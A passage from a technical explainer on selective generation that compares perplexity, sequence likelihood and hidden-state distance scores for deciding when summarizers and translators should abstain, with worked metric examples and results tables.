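# Combining hidden-state distance with perplexity and sequence likelihood to decide when a text generator should abstain

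## Selective generation and how it is measured

A text generator, such as a summarizer or translator, returns an output for every input, even when the output is bad, so whoever runs it has to decide which outputs users should see. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that is easy for a person to judge but hard for a program. A summarizer trained on BBC news was run on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For a story about a Kansas City man who fled the police, crashed his car into a bridge and jumped into a creek in his underwear, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave it the lowest mark on their scale. The summarizer produced the same sentence for an article about a skull-shaped potato crisp, and Ren and colleagues call it a common failure on CNN articles.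 A grammar check would not catch it, because the sentence is fluent English.

Selective generation means showing a model's output only when its predicted quality is high enough, and abstaining otherwise. A summarization system can abstain by hiding the text or by turning off the summary feature for that article. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduces a software package for scoring the uncertainty of language models, also mentions passing the query to a person or a more advanced model. The system must predict quality without a correct summary to compare against.

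Selective generation comes from classification with a reject option, which Chow studied in 1957 for character recognition. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep networks by pairing a classifier with a second function that decides, for each input, whether to return the classifier's answer or "don't know".

### What happens inside the generator

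Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. The decoding procedure picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the context for every later token.

The summarizer and the translator that Ren and colleagues tested are encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the whole input, and the decoder then writes the output using what the encoder computed. GPT-3 and most later large language models are decoder-only, meaning a single stack of layers processes the prompt and then continues it.

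In both designs, each layer turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) called the token's hidden state at that layer. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens gives one vector for the whole text. Ren and colleagues compute two such averages from the final layers, one over the encoder's states for the input and one over the decoder's states for the output. Texts that the network processes in similar ways tend to get vectors that are close together, so the distance between vectors can serve as a measure of familiarity.

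An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. Researchers call mildly different inputs near-OOD and strongly different ones far-OOD. For the BBC summarizer, articles from other news publishers are near-OOD, while Reddit stories and chat transcripts are far-OOD. Ren and colleagues supported this grouping by measuring how much each test set overlaps with the BBC training data in sequences of one to four words. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap was 6.2 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 1.2 for SAMSum, a set of casual dialogues. Even held-out BBC articles scored only 7.3.

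The border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a matter of convention. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs of an image classifier step by step. Accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step marks the point where the photographs stop being in-distribution.

### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a bad output

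Selective generation requires quality prediction, which estimates how good an output is. This is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks whether an input resembles the training data. Much of the research that selective generation borrows from was about OOD detection.

Guérin and colleagues explain how detecting OOD inputs differs from detecting a model's errors. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject correct answers on unfamiliar inputs and accept wrong answers on familiar ones. In their brightness example, rejecting every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each error caught. Where errors are dangerous, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

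Both situations turn up in summarization. From the same CNN and Daily Mail collection that produced the copyright notice, Ren and colleagues print summaries that raters scored 0.8 out of 1, one about a football manager's plans for next season and another about a student who left his headlights on all day. Averaged over 100 articles, ratings were 0.70 for BBC articles and 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail ones, so a rule that blocked everything from the other publishers would discard many usable summaries. The average for chat transcripts was 0.38, so a blanket rule would do less harm there. Familiar articles don't guarantee good summaries either, since the BBC average was only 0.70.

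In theory, one score should not be expected to catch both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives the best possible rejection rule for each task in classification. The best rule for catching errors rejects inputs whose most probable class is still not very probable. The best rule for catching OOD inputs rejects those in regions where familiar data are sparse relative to unfamiliar data. The two rules depend on different quantities, and the paper concludes that methods built for OOD detection often make error detection worse. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern from several recent studies. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers who want to catch a given model's errors should test a score on those errors and not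 on a stand-in task. All of this work concerns classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong, but the argument also applies to summaries and translations, which can be bad to different degrees.

### Two cheap signals, and why people combine them

Likelihood takes almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes token probabilities to generate text. An output is likely under the model when each chosen token had high probability, but if the model repeatedly chose among many candidates of similar probability, the output was one of many it could have produced. Perplexity and sequence probability each summarize the token probabilities as a single number.

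Hidden-state distance requires running reference texts, usually a sample of the training data, through the model beforehand and storing a vector that summarizes each text's hidden states. Scoring a new text then means measuring how far its vector lies from the reference vectors, which adds little computation to generation. The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who receives only finished text from a commercial service cannot use it.

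The usual argument for combining them distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, an article that reports three equally important events has no single best one-sentence summary, and more training would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Ren and colleagues, following earlier work on classifiers, treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so that together they cover both. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a matching distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as applying where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection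 where there was little or no training data. *LM-Polygraph* adds that distance scores capture only epistemic uncertainty, so they cannot flag an ambiguous input that resembles the training data.

The roles of hidden-state distance and output probability are not cleanly separate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' vectors landed among the cats', and a distance score picked them out barely better than chance. The network computes its probabilities from those same vectors, so where the vectors coincide, both signals fail. Li and colleagues also point out that classifiers can be confident about inputs unlike anything they have seen, and unsure about ordinary ones.

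Their target is OOD detection by classifiers, not quality prediction for text, and a model that writes summaries probably has to represent far more of its input than a three-class image classifier does. The overlap may well be smaller as a result. But the argument from two kinds of uncertainty only roughly explains why the signals might complement each other. Testing whether they do requires experiments with a measure of success.

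### Measuring the quality of an output

Any such experiment starts by giving each output a quality score, using a reference answer or a human judge that a live system would not have. Four measures recur in this literature:

- ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the output shares with a reference text.
- BLEURT is a neural network that scores a translation against a reference, mostly between 0 and 1, and agrees with human judges much better than word counts do.
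- AlignScore uses another language model to compare the output with the reference for meaning.
- Human rating asks people. Ren and colleagues had three crowdworkers mark each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness and fluency, took the median and divided by 5.

The choice of quality metric matters, and ROUGE calls for caution. BBC reference summaries are a single sentence, while CNN and Daily Mail ones run to several, so a summarizer trained on BBC articles loses ROUGE points on CNN and Daily Mail articles for its style alone. Its average score for single-word overlap fell by more than half, from 0.47 to 0.23, while human ratings fell by about a tenth. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) also point out that an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not" means the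 opposite but keeps nearly all its overlap. They recommend AlignScore for that reason.

### Measuring the score that decides

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the standard metric for OOD detection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank familiar inputs above OOD ones.

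Kendall's tau suits quality prediction better because it doesn't require dividing the outputs into two groups. It is the number of output pairs that the score and the quality measure put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

The two metrics can rank the same scores in opposite orders. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the encoder states of BBC articles from those of general web text. It separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC for OOD detection of 0.997, compared with 0.424 for perplexity. But its scores correlated less with human quality ratings over four datasets, with a tau of 0.233, compared with 0.300 for perplexity.

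Tau does not show how much a user gains from abstention, but a quality-abstention curve does. It plots the average quality of the outputs that remain after the worst-scoring 10%, 20%, 30% and so on are removed. With a good score, the curve rises early because bad outputs are removed first. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an equivalent curve for classifiers, plotting error rate against coverage, the share of inputs that still get an answer.

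The area under the curve condenses it into one number, but an awkward one to read. In Ren and colleagues' summarization experiment with human ratings, the areas for all the scores they tried fell between 0.441 and 0.481. Without knowing what random rejection or perfect rejection would achieve on the same outputs, nobody can say whether that gap is large. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) supplies both reference points:

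PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for ideal rejection − area for random rejection)

Suppose a summarizer writes four summaries of quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Ideally, they would be rejected from worst to best, starting with 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.8. Suppose the actual score leads to rejecting 0.8 first, then 0.2, then 0.3. The table gives the average quality of the remaining summaries at each stage, with the mean of each column used in place of the area under its curve.

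| Summaries kept | Ideal order | Score's order | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.742 | 0.629 | 0.550 |

The PRR is (0.629 − 0.550) / (0.742 − 0.550), or about 0.41. The ideal order gets 1 by construction, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from rejecting one good summary early. Random rejection gets 0, and an order that removes the best summaries first gets a negative value, in this case −1.

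Some researchers also use AUROC for quality prediction, by counting every output above some quality threshold as correct and the rest as incorrect. Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice of threshold has been arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. In the example of the four summaries, the score's ordering has an AUROC of 0.67 with a threshold of 0.25. The same ordering gets 0.5, no better than chance, with a threshold of 0.5, and a perfect 1 with a threshold of 0.85. PRR avoids this problem by using the quality values directly.

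PRR does not measure how good the outputs are. A summarizer that writes only poor summaries can have a PRR of 1 if the score removes the worst ones first. PRR also depends on what is in the test set. If half the inputs are BBC articles and half are chat transcripts, which the BBC summarizer handles badly, a score that separates articles from chats will have a high PRR even if it cannot distinguish a good summary of a BBC article from a bad one.

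## What perplexity and sequence likelihood capture, and where they fail

### From token probabilities to one number

Write x for the input and y for an output of T tokens. At step t, the model gives the token it writes a probability p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x), where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₍<T₎, x)

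The sequence probability score is 1 − P(y | x), so a higher score means a less probable output. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so programs usually add logarithms instead. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood, and perplexity follows from it:

average log-likelihood = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | y₍<T₎, x)]

perplexity = exp(−average log-likelihood)

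A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one half.

Perplexity and sequence likelihood measure how probable an exact wording is, not whether it is true or useful. If a model could express a correct answer in ten equally good ways, each wording gets about a tenth of that answer's probability, while a false answer with only one natural phrasing can keep nearly all of its own.

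### The effect of length

Suppose a model answers one question with two tokens at probability 0.5 each, and another with twenty tokens at probability 0.9 each. The short answer has a sequence probability of 0.25 and a perplexity of 2. The long answer has a sequence probability of 0.12 and a perplexity of 1.11. The long answer is therefore riskier by sequence probability but safer by perplexity.

Whether sequence likelihood or the per-token average is the better score depends on what counts as a bad output. If one wrong token ruins the answer, as in a sum or a date, and the probabilities are roughly the chances that each token is right, sequence likelihood is better, because longer answers are riskier when every token is another chance to go wrong. If quality is closer to the share of the text that is good, the per-token average is better.

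Averaging also makes a single doubtful token count for less in a longer answer. Suppose one token gets probability 0.1 and every other token gets 0.99. The perplexity is 1.60 for a five-token answer but only 1.13 for a twenty-token answer, although the doubtful token may be just as wrong. *LBR* (2026) describes an extreme case in language models that recommend items by writing out their titles. These models are restricted to titles in the catalogue, so the first few tokens can determine the title and leave the rest nearly certain. Dividing the log-likelihood by length then favors long titles, while leaving it undivided favors short ones.

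### The models and test sets of Ren and colleagues

Ren and colleagues measured how well perplexity holds up as inputs move away from the training data. Their BBC summarizer is PEGASUS, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on a collection called XSum. Besides held-out XSum articles, CNN/DailyMail articles and the SAMSum chats, they tested it on three other collections:

- Newsroom, articles from 38 major news publications
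- Reddit TIFU, informal stories that Reddit users posted with their own summaries
- ForumSum, casual conversations with carefully written summaries

Ren and colleagues' translator is a smaller Transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models), trained from English to French on WMT15, a dataset from a yearly translation competition. To choose each translation, it tracked ten candidates and partly corrected their scores for length. The test sentences came from three WMT news and discussion sets, five domains of the OPUS collection, and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments. To fit their distance scores, they drew 10,000 examples each from XSum and the web collection C4, and 100,000 sentence pairs each from WMT15 and the web collection ParaCrawl.

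These 2022 experiments used models that were each built for one task. A general-purpose assistant is trained on far more kinds of text, so the numbers below may not apply to it.

### Perplexity on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The table shows how perplexity alone performed on the summarizer. AUROC measures how well perplexity separates each set from XSum, and tau measures how closely its ranking of summaries within a set matches human ratings.

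| Test set | AUROC for OOD detection | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (in-domain) | – | 0.256 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.186 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | not rated |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.909 | 0.081 |
| ForumSum | 0.800 | not rated |
| SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.068 |

Perplexity detects stories and conversations fairly well. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it does worse than chance, because the summarizer's outputs there tend to have lower perplexity than its outputs on BBC articles. The tau column shows the opposite pattern, with perplexity ranking summaries least accurately on the sets it detects best. So high perplexity can indicate that the input is a chat transcript but is almost useless for identifying which chat summaries are usable.

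Each set has only 100 rated summaries, so chance alone typically moves tau by about 0.07, and the values for Reddit TIFU and SAMSum are compatible with no relationship. The fall from 0.256 to 0.068 is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The tau of 0.300 over all four rated sets together is higher than on any single set because it also reflects how well perplexity separates news from conversations.

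The translation results rest on 1,000 sentence pairs per set and on BLEURT instead of people. The sets appear in order of average quality.

| Test set | Average BLEURT | AUROC for OOD detection | Tau with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS law | 0.781 | 0.392 | 0.389 |
| WMT news 2014 | 0.731 | 0.570 | 0.337 |
| WMT15 held-out (in-domain) | 0.674 | – | 0.309 |
| WMT discussion 2015, test | 0.671 | 0.494 | 0.375 |
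| WMT discussion 2015, development | 0.664 | 0.496 | 0.352 |
| OPUS medical | 0.643 | 0.363 | 0.224 |
| OPUS IT | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.225 |
| MTNT | 0.565 | 0.633 | 0.341 |
| OPUS subtitles | 0.552 | 0.359 | 0.227 |
| OPUS Koran | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.222 |

Within a single dataset, perplexity loses less of its usefulness here than in summarization. Tau stays above 0.3 on the news, discussion and law datasets and drops to about 0.22 on four of the less familiar ones. The noisy Reddit comments don't fit this trend.

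Perplexity is more misleading when comparing outputs across datasets. The translator's outputs for IT text and subtitles tend to have lower perplexity than its outputs for held-out training-style sentences, yet they are clearly worse. A single perplexity cutoff for all domains would tend to accept subtitles more readily than text the translator handles better. The law set has a similarly low AUROC, but its low perplexity matches its quality, since the legal translations are the best of any set.

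### The case for likelihood

On familiar inputs, perplexity works well for how little computation it needs. The translation model was trained to raise the likelihood of good translations, so likelihood reflects quality to some extent on similar text. On the held-out WMT15 sentences, perplexity has a tau of 0.309, compared with 0.184 for COMET, a separate neural network trained on human judgments of translations, and 0.184 for Prism, a translation model covering 39 languages. COMET does better on most of the other sets. In summarization, a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary beat perplexity even on XSum, 0.337 to 0.256, but it has to be run on every article.

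Perplexity and sequence likelihood can also be computed without reference texts, graded outputs or access to hidden states. If a commercial service returns token probabilities with the text, its customers can compute both scores themselves.

Results on newer models also give likelihood some support. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) call sequence probability and perplexity "trivial yet robust" baselines. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, sequence probability reached a PRR of 0.687, and the best method that samples several answers and compares them reached 0.714. They report that leading methods of that type add 315% to 700% to computing time.

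### Sequence probability or perplexity?

The same experiments show no fixed winner between the two likelihood scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues' main proposal combines sequence probability with token-level distances, but they also report each likelihood score alone. These are some of the PRR values for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Quality measure | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
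| SAMSum (conversation summaries) | ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.080 |
| SAMSum | AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.308 |
| SciQ (science questions) | AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.197 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy | 0.380 | 0.259 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions, long answers) | ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.425 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) | ROUGE-L | −0.155 | 0.215 |
| PubMedQA | AlignScore | −0.011 | −0.044 |
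| XSum | ROUGE-L | −0.343 | −0.384 |
| XSum | AlignScore | −0.128 | −0.108 |

Across the sixteen pairings of dataset and quality measure, perplexity does better in eight, sequence probability does better in seven, and they tie in one. Some of these results fit the reasoning about length. Sequence probability does better on GSM8K, where one false step spoils a mathematics solution, and perplexity does better on MedQUAD, where a long medical answer can be partly right.

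SAMSum is harder to explain that way, because which score does better depends on how quality is measured, even for the same summaries. One possible reason is that ROUGE-L depends on a summary's length, which would favor any score that also depends on length. Whatever the cause, anyone choosing between the two scores has to first decide how to measure quality.

On XSum, all four values are negative, so discarding the least likely summaries leaves a worse set than discarding at random. But *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports positive PRRs, 0.33 for sequence probability and 0.37 for perplexity, also on XSum with Llama 3.1 8B and AlignScore. The paper describes AlignScore as comparing the summary with the article, not with a reference summary, which could explain part of the gap. Differences in prompts or decoding could also contribute. Neither set of results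 is a reliable basis for predicting how likelihood will behave on another summarizer.

### Correcting for length

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* is mainly about how uncertainty scores vary with output length. Vashurin and colleagues used 2,000 examples from each of several datasets to fit a straight line predicting each score from length. Their sequence score is −log P, where P is the probability of the output sequence, and it ranks outputs the same way 1 − P does. Their perplexity is the negative average log-likelihood, without the usual exponential.

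For Llama 3.1 8B on German-English translation, the slope against normalized output length was 0.445 for sequence probability and −0.076 for perplexity, so longer translations look riskier by the first score and slightly safer by the second. On XSum the slopes were 0.142 and −0.261. Perplexity has the stronger length bias there because dividing by length overcorrects.

A trend in an uncertainty score with output length is a fault only if quality doesn't follow the same trend. In translation, quality mostly doesn't, because the source sentence largely determines the translation's length. In GSM8K, longer solutions are wrong more often because harder problems need more steps, so the score's increase with length is partly justified.

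The correction for translation subtracts what the fitted line predicts for an output of that length:

corrected score = u(y) − (α × length + β)

Here u(y) is the raw score, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. In the earlier example, −log P is 1.39 for the two-token answer and 2.11 for the twenty-token one. If past outputs follow the line 1.0 + 0.1 × length, the predicted values are 1.2 and 3.0, so the corrected scores are 0.19 and −0.89. The long answer is much more probable than is usual for its length, and the short one is slightly less probable than usual.

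Fitting this line requires only past outputs and their scores. Where quality does depend on length, Vashurin and colleagues also subtract a second fitted line that predicts quality from length, so that lengths associated with bad outputs still raise the score. Fitting the second line requires graded examples.

The correction helps most where the raw score was worst. On Finnish-English translation with Llama 3.1 8B, with quality measured by a version of COMET, it raised sequence probability's PRR from 0.19 to 0.47, while perplexity's stayed at 0.52. Length therefore accounted for most of the gap between the two scores on that dataset. Averaged over all translation sets and three models, the correction raised PRR by 0.09 for sequence probability and 0.05 for perplexity.

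On GSM8K, the correction raised perplexity's score by 0.09 on average but left sequence probability's unchanged, as one would expect if sequence probability's raw penalty for long solutions was already about right. On XSum, the gains were 0.03 for sequence probability and 0.01 for perplexity.

Correcting for length doesn't always improve results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) replaced raw probabilities with length-normalized ones in a larger uncertainty score for models that answer questions about images. Performance rose slightly on some tasks and fell slightly on others. The answers were short, so there was probably little variation in length to correct for.

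Vashurin and colleagues also acknowledge that their correction does not address out-of-domain inputs. It would fix the translator's low perplexity on subtitles only if length were the cause.

### What instruction tuning does to token probabilities

Most people use instruction-tuned language models. Developers make these by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and training it further on examples of requests and good responses. This changes the model's token probabilities, so likelihood results from a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

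The clearest comparisons are between models that start from the same pretrained weights. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Pythia with Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of it, on questions about cause and effect. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many answers, fell from 1.32 in Pythia to 0.92 in Dolly. Calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share that are right, rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

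*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1%, and putting the question in the usual chat format added a further 2.74%.

Confident errors also become more common after tuning. In one setting in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of the false answers from the base version of Mistral had a certainty of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of those from the tuned version had a certainty of 0.9 or higher.

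Tuning doesn't always damage calibration. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found higher confidence after tuning but no uniform change in calibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration got worse on multiple-choice questions, but that some measures may improve on open-ended questions, which are closer to what a text generator handles.

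Selective generation requires scores that rank good outputs above bad ones, which is not quite the same as calibration. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a bad answer from 0.60 to 0.90 and that of a good answer from 0.70 to 0.95. Calibration may be much worse, but the good answer still ranks first, so the PRR doesn't change. Tuning harms the ranking only if it raises bad outputs above good ones, or pushes so many probabilities so close to 1 that the remaining differences are mostly noise.

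There is less evidence on ranking, and some of it is favorable. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder on short programming problems. Tuning made the model more confident in programs that failed their tests, but it also raised the AUROC for separating passing from failing programs by confidence, from 0.439 to 0.565. The base model's score was below 0.5 because it was slightly more confident in its failures than in its successes. Tuning reversed that order, though 0.565 is still close to chance.

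A threshold chosen before tuning can fail afterward, even if tuning improves the ranking. In the example with two answers, a rule that accepts anything above 0.65 would have rejected the bad answer before tuning but would accept both answers afterward.

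## Measuring distance in encoder and decoder states

Perplexity fails to flag CNN and Daily Mail articles because the BBC summarizer is at least as confident on them as on BBC articles. A distance score does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can flag an article even when every token of the summary has a high probability.

### From a text to a distance

Ren and colleagues start from in-domain pairs, such as a BBC article and its reference summary. Averaging the final-layer hidden states gives an input vector z for the article, from the encoder, and an output vector w for the summary, from the decoder:

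z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

w = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T

Here hᵢ is the encoder's state for the i-th of L input tokens, and gᵢ is the decoder's state for the i-th of T output tokens. Each vector has 1,024 numbers in the summarizer and 512 in the translator.

Next, they describe where such vectors usually lie. They fit one Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the input vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the output vectors of the reference summaries. Each Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new vector is then

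MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single number, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, so a value three standard deviations out has an MD of 9. With many numbers, the inverse covariance applies the same kind of scaling in every direction. Apart from a constant, MD is twice the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density, so a high MD means the vector lies where training data would be rare under the fitted Gaussian.

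*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance and its variants beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin at detecting requests outside a dialogue system's range. Without scaling, Euclidean distance treats a gap of one unit the same in every direction, even where familiar texts routinely differ by ten.

Mahalanobis distance requires estimating a large covariance matrix. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, and the standard estimate has no inverse with fewer than 1,025 examples. Ren and colleagues have enough data to avoid this problem, but a team with a small in-domain collection may not. On the same kind of dialogue task, *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that more robust estimates of the covariance consistently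 beat the standard one when examples were few. Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one, worked best with five or ten examples per type of request.

To score a new article, the system generates a summary as usual, averages the hidden states it has already computed, and calculates one MD for the input and one for the output. This step does not require a reference summary.

### Subtracting a background

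A text can have a high MD for reasons that have little to do with its domain, perhaps because it is very short or full of numbers. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is meant to remove that part of the score. Ren and colleagues fit a second pair of Gaussians to a broad background collection, C4 for the summarizer and ParaCrawl for the translator. They then subtract:

RMD = MD to the in-domain Gaussian − MD to the background Gaussian

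A high RMD means a text fits the background better than it fits the training data. RMD came from classification, where the background Gaussian covered the training data of all classes together. A text generator has no classes, so the background Gaussian covers general web text instead.

The two output Gaussians come from different kinds of text. Ren and colleagues use human-written reference summaries for the in-domain Gaussian and the summarizer's own summaries of C4 documents for the background one. They use generated summaries for the background because web pages don't come with reference summaries, and because a summarizer running on unfamiliar pages may produce defective text, which sharpens the contrast with good in-domain summaries. Output RMD therefore measures whether a summary is closer to a real BBC summary or to what this model writes for an arbitrary web page, so it partly measures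 quality as well as topic.

To see what subtraction does, suppose the vectors have only two numbers and both Gaussians have mean zero. In-domain texts have a variance of 1 in each direction. Background texts have a variance of 1 in the first direction and 25 in the second.

| Vector | MD to in-domain | MD to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 0.36 | 8.64 |
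| (10, 0) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

By MD, the text at (4, 0) is more unusual than the one at (0, 3), but RMD reverses the order. In the first direction, in-domain and general text vary by the same amount, so a large value is no evidence that a text comes from another domain. In the second, in-domain texts stay close together while general text spreads widely. A value of 3 there is rare for a BBC article but ordinary for a web page, so the subtraction removes little of the text's MD.

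The text at (10, 0) in the last row is unlike anything in either collection, yet its RMD is zero. RMD can miss such inputs, which plain MD would catch.

Zero is also not an exact border between the domains. At (4, 0), the in-domain density is five times the background density, because the background Gaussian spreads its probability over a wider area. This doesn't affect how RMD ranks texts, but it is a reason to choose a cutoff from data instead of assuming that a text with a negative score is safe.

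### A classifier or nearest neighbors instead

Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two collections apart. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. They use that sum, the logarithm of the odds that a text belongs to the background, as the score.

The classifier and RMD are closely related. If both collections follow Gaussians and are equally large, Bayes' rule gives

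log-odds of background = ½ × RMD + constant

When the two covariance matrices are equal, the squared terms in RMD cancel and leave a weighted sum, which is the form of a logistic regression. RMD's boundary can be curved if the matrices differ, but the classifier's is always flat. In the example above, RMD equals 0.96 times the square of the second number, so it rises in both directions away from zero. No flat boundary can separate a narrow cloud from a wide one with the same center. In real data the centers differ too, so the classifier can separate the clouds to some extent.

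Nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of either cloud. It stores the reference vectors and measures how far a new vector lies from the k-th closest. Unlike MD and RMD, it requires choosing k. Ren and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and set k to 1,000, following the recommendations of Sun and colleagues, who proposed the score in 2022. If the reference set was the same 10,000 articles, k is a tenth of the collection, so the score is hardly local. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these settings may not suit text generators and that finding better ones would require separate validation data.

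### How well the scores detect unfamiliar articles

These are the AUROCs for separating each collection from BBC articles:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Input nearest neighbor | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.955 |
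| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Output nearest neighbor | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |

All the scores detect Reddit stories and chats well, so the news collections are more useful for comparing them. On news, every distance score beats perplexity, which does worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging perplexity over ten runs of the summarizer, each with a random part of the network switched off, still gives an AUROC of only 0.497 on those articles.

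Subtracting the background distance helps most for inputs, raising the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828. For outputs, MD reaches 0.944 without the subtraction. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from reference summaries, which would make output distance more sensitive.

The classifier is the best at detecting unfamiliar text but the worst at separating mildly unfamiliar text from strongly unfamiliar text. The two news collections score between BBC articles and conversations under RMD, but their classifier scores largely overlap with those of conversations. The classifier can detect unfamiliar text from any feature that BBC text has and other text lacks, and a CNN article may lack that feature as completely as a chat does. Human raters gave the CNN and Daily Mail summaries much better marks than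 the chat summaries, so a score that is similar for both predicts quality poorly. This probably explains why the classifier's scores correlated with human ratings less than perplexity did.

Some of these figures look fragile. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the summarization test with the same type of model, also fine-tuned on XSum. They left out ForumSum, which has since been retracted. Perplexity's AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was almost unchanged, at 0.417, but the distance scores moved a long way:

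| Score on CNN/DailyMail | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| Input nearest neighbor | 0.887 | 0.543 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| Output nearest neighbor | 0.860 | 0.742 |

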